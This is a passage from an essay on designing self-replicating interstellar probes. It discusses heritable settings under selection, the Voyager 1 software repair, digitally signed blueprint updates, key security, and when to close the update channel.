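Knowledge of the surroundings is harder to give up. A map of one asteroid's ores is useless at the next star, but a probe might discover that some common mineral ruins its furnace lining. If it can't pass this on, each of its offspring has to relearn it. If relearning such things takes ten years per generation, it adds 200,000 years over 20,000 generations, or 1% of a 20-million-year crossing. If it takes a century, it adds 10%. And if 5% of probes die relearning, a lineage that averaged 1.6 successful offspring per probe would average 1.52 and still grow. So probes can discard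 everything they learn as long as most of their offspring can relearn what they need, but not if survival depends on a discovery that only one probe in a thousand makes.

### Passing on a short list

Designers could compromise by letting each parent pass on a few settings, such as the furnace temperature for a given ore, each limited to a fixed range. Three settings with 16 permitted values each give 4,096 combinations, few enough for engineers to simulate them all before launch. The probe would store these settings outside the blueprint, and the blueprint check would still cover everything else.

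The settings would be heritable, though, so selection could act on them. If one setting let probes spend between 20 and 100 years surveying, the lines with the lowest values would reproduce soonest and the population would move towards 20. Selection could never take it below 20, because the range is part of the sealed blueprint. Designers should assume that every setting will end up at whichever permitted value leaves the most offspring, and put a setting on the list only if they could accept that value throughout the galaxy. This rules out survey length but probably not furnace temperature.

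Control-network weights don't pass it either, because there are too many to examine. Ellery and Eiben mention the nematode worm as a possible model for a minimal network, and it has about 5,000 connections. At 8 bits each, their weights have about 10¹²⁰⁴¹ possible combinations, and nobody could say which of them breeds fastest. Freitas and Merkle say more generally that replicators become less safe as they gather information from more diverse sources and pass more versatile memories to their offspring.

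In a stricter version of the list, a parent passes on only what it has measured itself, so a mistaken value lasts for one generation. The offspring has to make its own measurements before it reads its parent's, or it may adopt the inherited values and pass them on as its own.

Ellery and Eiben considered allowing learning but shaping it, for example by building some knowledge into the networks beforehand. They doubted this would work and warned that partial control is more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of control. The warning seems right for networks with thousands of weights but is less convincing for three numbers with fixed limits.

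### A repair from 24 billion kilometres away

Engineers have already rewritten the software of a damaged machine in interstellar space. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023, according to a NASA statement reproduced by collectSPACE. It was still receiving commands. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* traces the problem to the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages data for transmission. It reports that on 3 March 2024 the team noticed a different signal from one section of that computer. The signal contained a readout of the computer's memory, which the engineers could compare with an earlier readout.

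A single failed chip had corrupted about 3% of that memory, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026). Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers moved its code elsewhere. Because no single free space was large enough for all of it, they split the code into pieces and corrected the references to its old location. Readable data came back on 20 April, after a 45-hour round trip.

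The repair did not last three years. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that on 14 November 2026 the team learned that an antenna in Australia was picking up Voyager's carrier signal but no data. NASA suspects the computer that formats the data and is looking into a possible link with a 48-hour loss of contact in October. On 18 November the spacecraft became the first to reach one light-day from Earth, so a command and its reply now take two days. RBC-Ukraine's *Voyager 1 подает сигнал, но не передает данных* reports that in late November the data had still not returned, and the team was checking the signal daily and sending commands once a week.

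The 2024 fix was specific to one damaged machine. If Voyager could reproduce, its offspring would have working chips and would gain nothing from code split up to avoid a fault they didn't have. The repaired memory also no longer matched the original bit for bit, although the program did the same job. A probe therefore needs to be free to rearrange its working memory, much as the Embryonics chip rearranges its cells, while the blueprint check compares only the master copy with the original.

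A probe would also have to do this without help. Voyager was recovered 158 days after it failed, which allowed at most 84 consecutive exchanges with Earth at 45 hours each. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, as Paul notes in *Voyager 1 is almost one light-day from Earth*. At that distance, 84 exchanges would take about 700 years.

### Signing an update

Some faults require a change that offspring inherit. The clock that resets to zero after 400 years, for example, is a design mistake that every probe shares. To correct it, the designers have to change the blueprint in probes that are already light years away, without letting anything else change it.

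The designers could sign each update digitally, as software companies do. They would keep a private key at home and use it to calculate a signature for each update. Every probe would carry the matching public key in its sealed master and use it to check that the signature fits the update. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, and changing even one bit of an update makes its signature invalid.

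A signed update would contain the new text, a version number and the fingerprint of the complete updated blueprint. The probe leaves the original master unchanged, stores the update beside it and combines the two when it builds. The blueprint check then compares the result with the signed fingerprint. Because that fingerprint comes from home, the probe still follows the earlier rule that it must never calculate its own replacement. The updated blueprint is as brittle as the old one, since a random error in either the master or the update makes the check fail. If the designers had also encrypted the construction program using the original fingerprint as the key, they would have to send a newly encrypted program with every update.

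The private key is the weak point, because anyone who stole it could rewrite every probe within reach of a transmitter. The designers could give five keys to different holders and have the probes accept only updates signed with at least three of them. They could also make each probe wait, say, 50 years before using an update. If the owners notice a theft one year after the thief transmits a false update, they can send a cancellation, which will reach each probe one year after the update because both signals travel at the speed of light. The delay protects the probes unless the thief transmits from a place much closer to them than home is. A cancellation should only be able to block an update, so that a forged one would only leave the probes with their old blueprint.

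### Years of delay

Radio updates would catch up with an expanding fleet. In Kowald's example, the frontier advances 5 light years per 1,000-year generation, and a radio signal travels 200 times as fast. But the designers can't correct a fault until they hear of it, so if a probe 1,000 light years away reports one, the correction reaches the frontier about 2,000 years later, or two generations. From 50,000 light years, the exchange takes about 100,000 years, or 100 generations.

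Reports also need transmitters, which Ellery and Eiben would leave out. They want their machines to receive messages but not send any to each other, to keep them from pooling their computing power. Without transmitters, probes can't report faults or relay updates, and people at home would have to learn about problems from nearby test probes. If designers do allow relays, signatures prevent a faulty relay from altering an update without the next probe detecting the change, though the relay can still lose or delay the update.

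Freitas and Merkle mention a more extreme arrangement, a broadcast replicator, which receives its blueprint from outside instead of storing it. Such a probe would have no stored blueprint for radiation to change, but home would have to keep transmitting for 20 million years. If the transmissions stopped, reproduction would end everywhere.

### When a probe misses an update

Some probes will miss updates because an antenna fails or points the wrong way during a flight. If each update depends on the one before, and a probe has a 90% chance of receiving each, only 35% of probes will have a complete set after ten updates. Designers can avoid this by making every update contain all the changes since the original. Then 90% of probes will have the latest version, and the others can catch up with the next one they receive. A probe should also refuse any update with a lower version number than the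 one it has, or somebody could replay an old message to bring back an old fault.

The harder question is what a probe should do after a long silence. Home could send a signed message every century even if nothing had changed, and the messages would arrive about a century apart at any distance. Suppose a probe has heard nothing for 5,000 years:

| Rule | If home has stopped sending | If only this line's receivers are faulty |
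|---|---|---|
| Stop reproducing | The whole mission ends | The faulty line ends |
| Carry on with the last version | The mission continues | The faulty line keeps the old version |

The second rule risks favoring probes that cannot receive updates. Suppose an update extends every probe's survey by fifty years. Probes that miss it will have shorter generations and outgrow those that follow it. If they miss it because of a receiver defect that parents build into their offspring, selection will spread the defect until home can no longer reach the probes that remain. Parents can reduce this risk by testing each new receiver before launch, as they test a new checker, using good and deliberately spoiled messages stored in the master.

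### Closed or open?

A closed blueprint protects the lineage from thieves and forged messages, but leaves it with every mistake its designers made. This matters less if the designers can launch new probes. Suppose that after 10,000 years they develop one that flies at 2% of the speed of light instead of 1%, which shortens a generation from 1,000 years to 750. The old frontier is then 50 light years away, and the new probes overtake it after another 30,000 years, 200 light years from home. New launches therefore allow some adaptation without rewriting old machines. But they can't save distant probes that are already failing, or restrain probes whose limit on replication turns out to be too generous.

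An authorised channel could do both, but designers would have to protect the receiver, the keys and the signature checker as carefully as the blueprint check. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the design contains a fatal mistake that an update could correct. If the designers consider a hijacked fleet just as bad as a dead one, the channel is worth having as long as the chance of a hijacking is below 10%. If they consider it 100 times worse, the chance has to be below 0.1%. Keeping a key safe that reliably for 20 million years seems far beyond the ability of any institution we know of.

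The channel is also risky when nobody attacks it, because a mistaken update goes to every probe, and a fatal one could end the lineage in one generation. To guard against this, each parent could build one offspring from the old version and one from the new until a second signed message confirms that the new version works. If it fails, a lineage with 1.6 successful offspring per probe drops to 0.8, so it shrinks by a fifth each generation until the designers withdraw the update. The lineage can survive a few generations of this near home, but probably not the 100 generations that an exchange with the far side of the galaxy would take.

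These considerations favour closing the update channel after a set period. Serious design mistakes are likely to show up early, since the faulty clock would fail on the first flight, and updates are most useful while the probes are close enough for a quick reply. The designers could have probes accept updates for the first 5,000 years, say, and then treat the latest version as final. By then the frontier would be only 25 light years away. The key would have to stay secret for thousands of years instead of millions, which is still much longer than anyone has kept a key secret. The probes would also need a reliable calendar, and a probe that lost track of the date should accept no more updates. After the deadline, no probe could receive a new fix, even for a serious fault.
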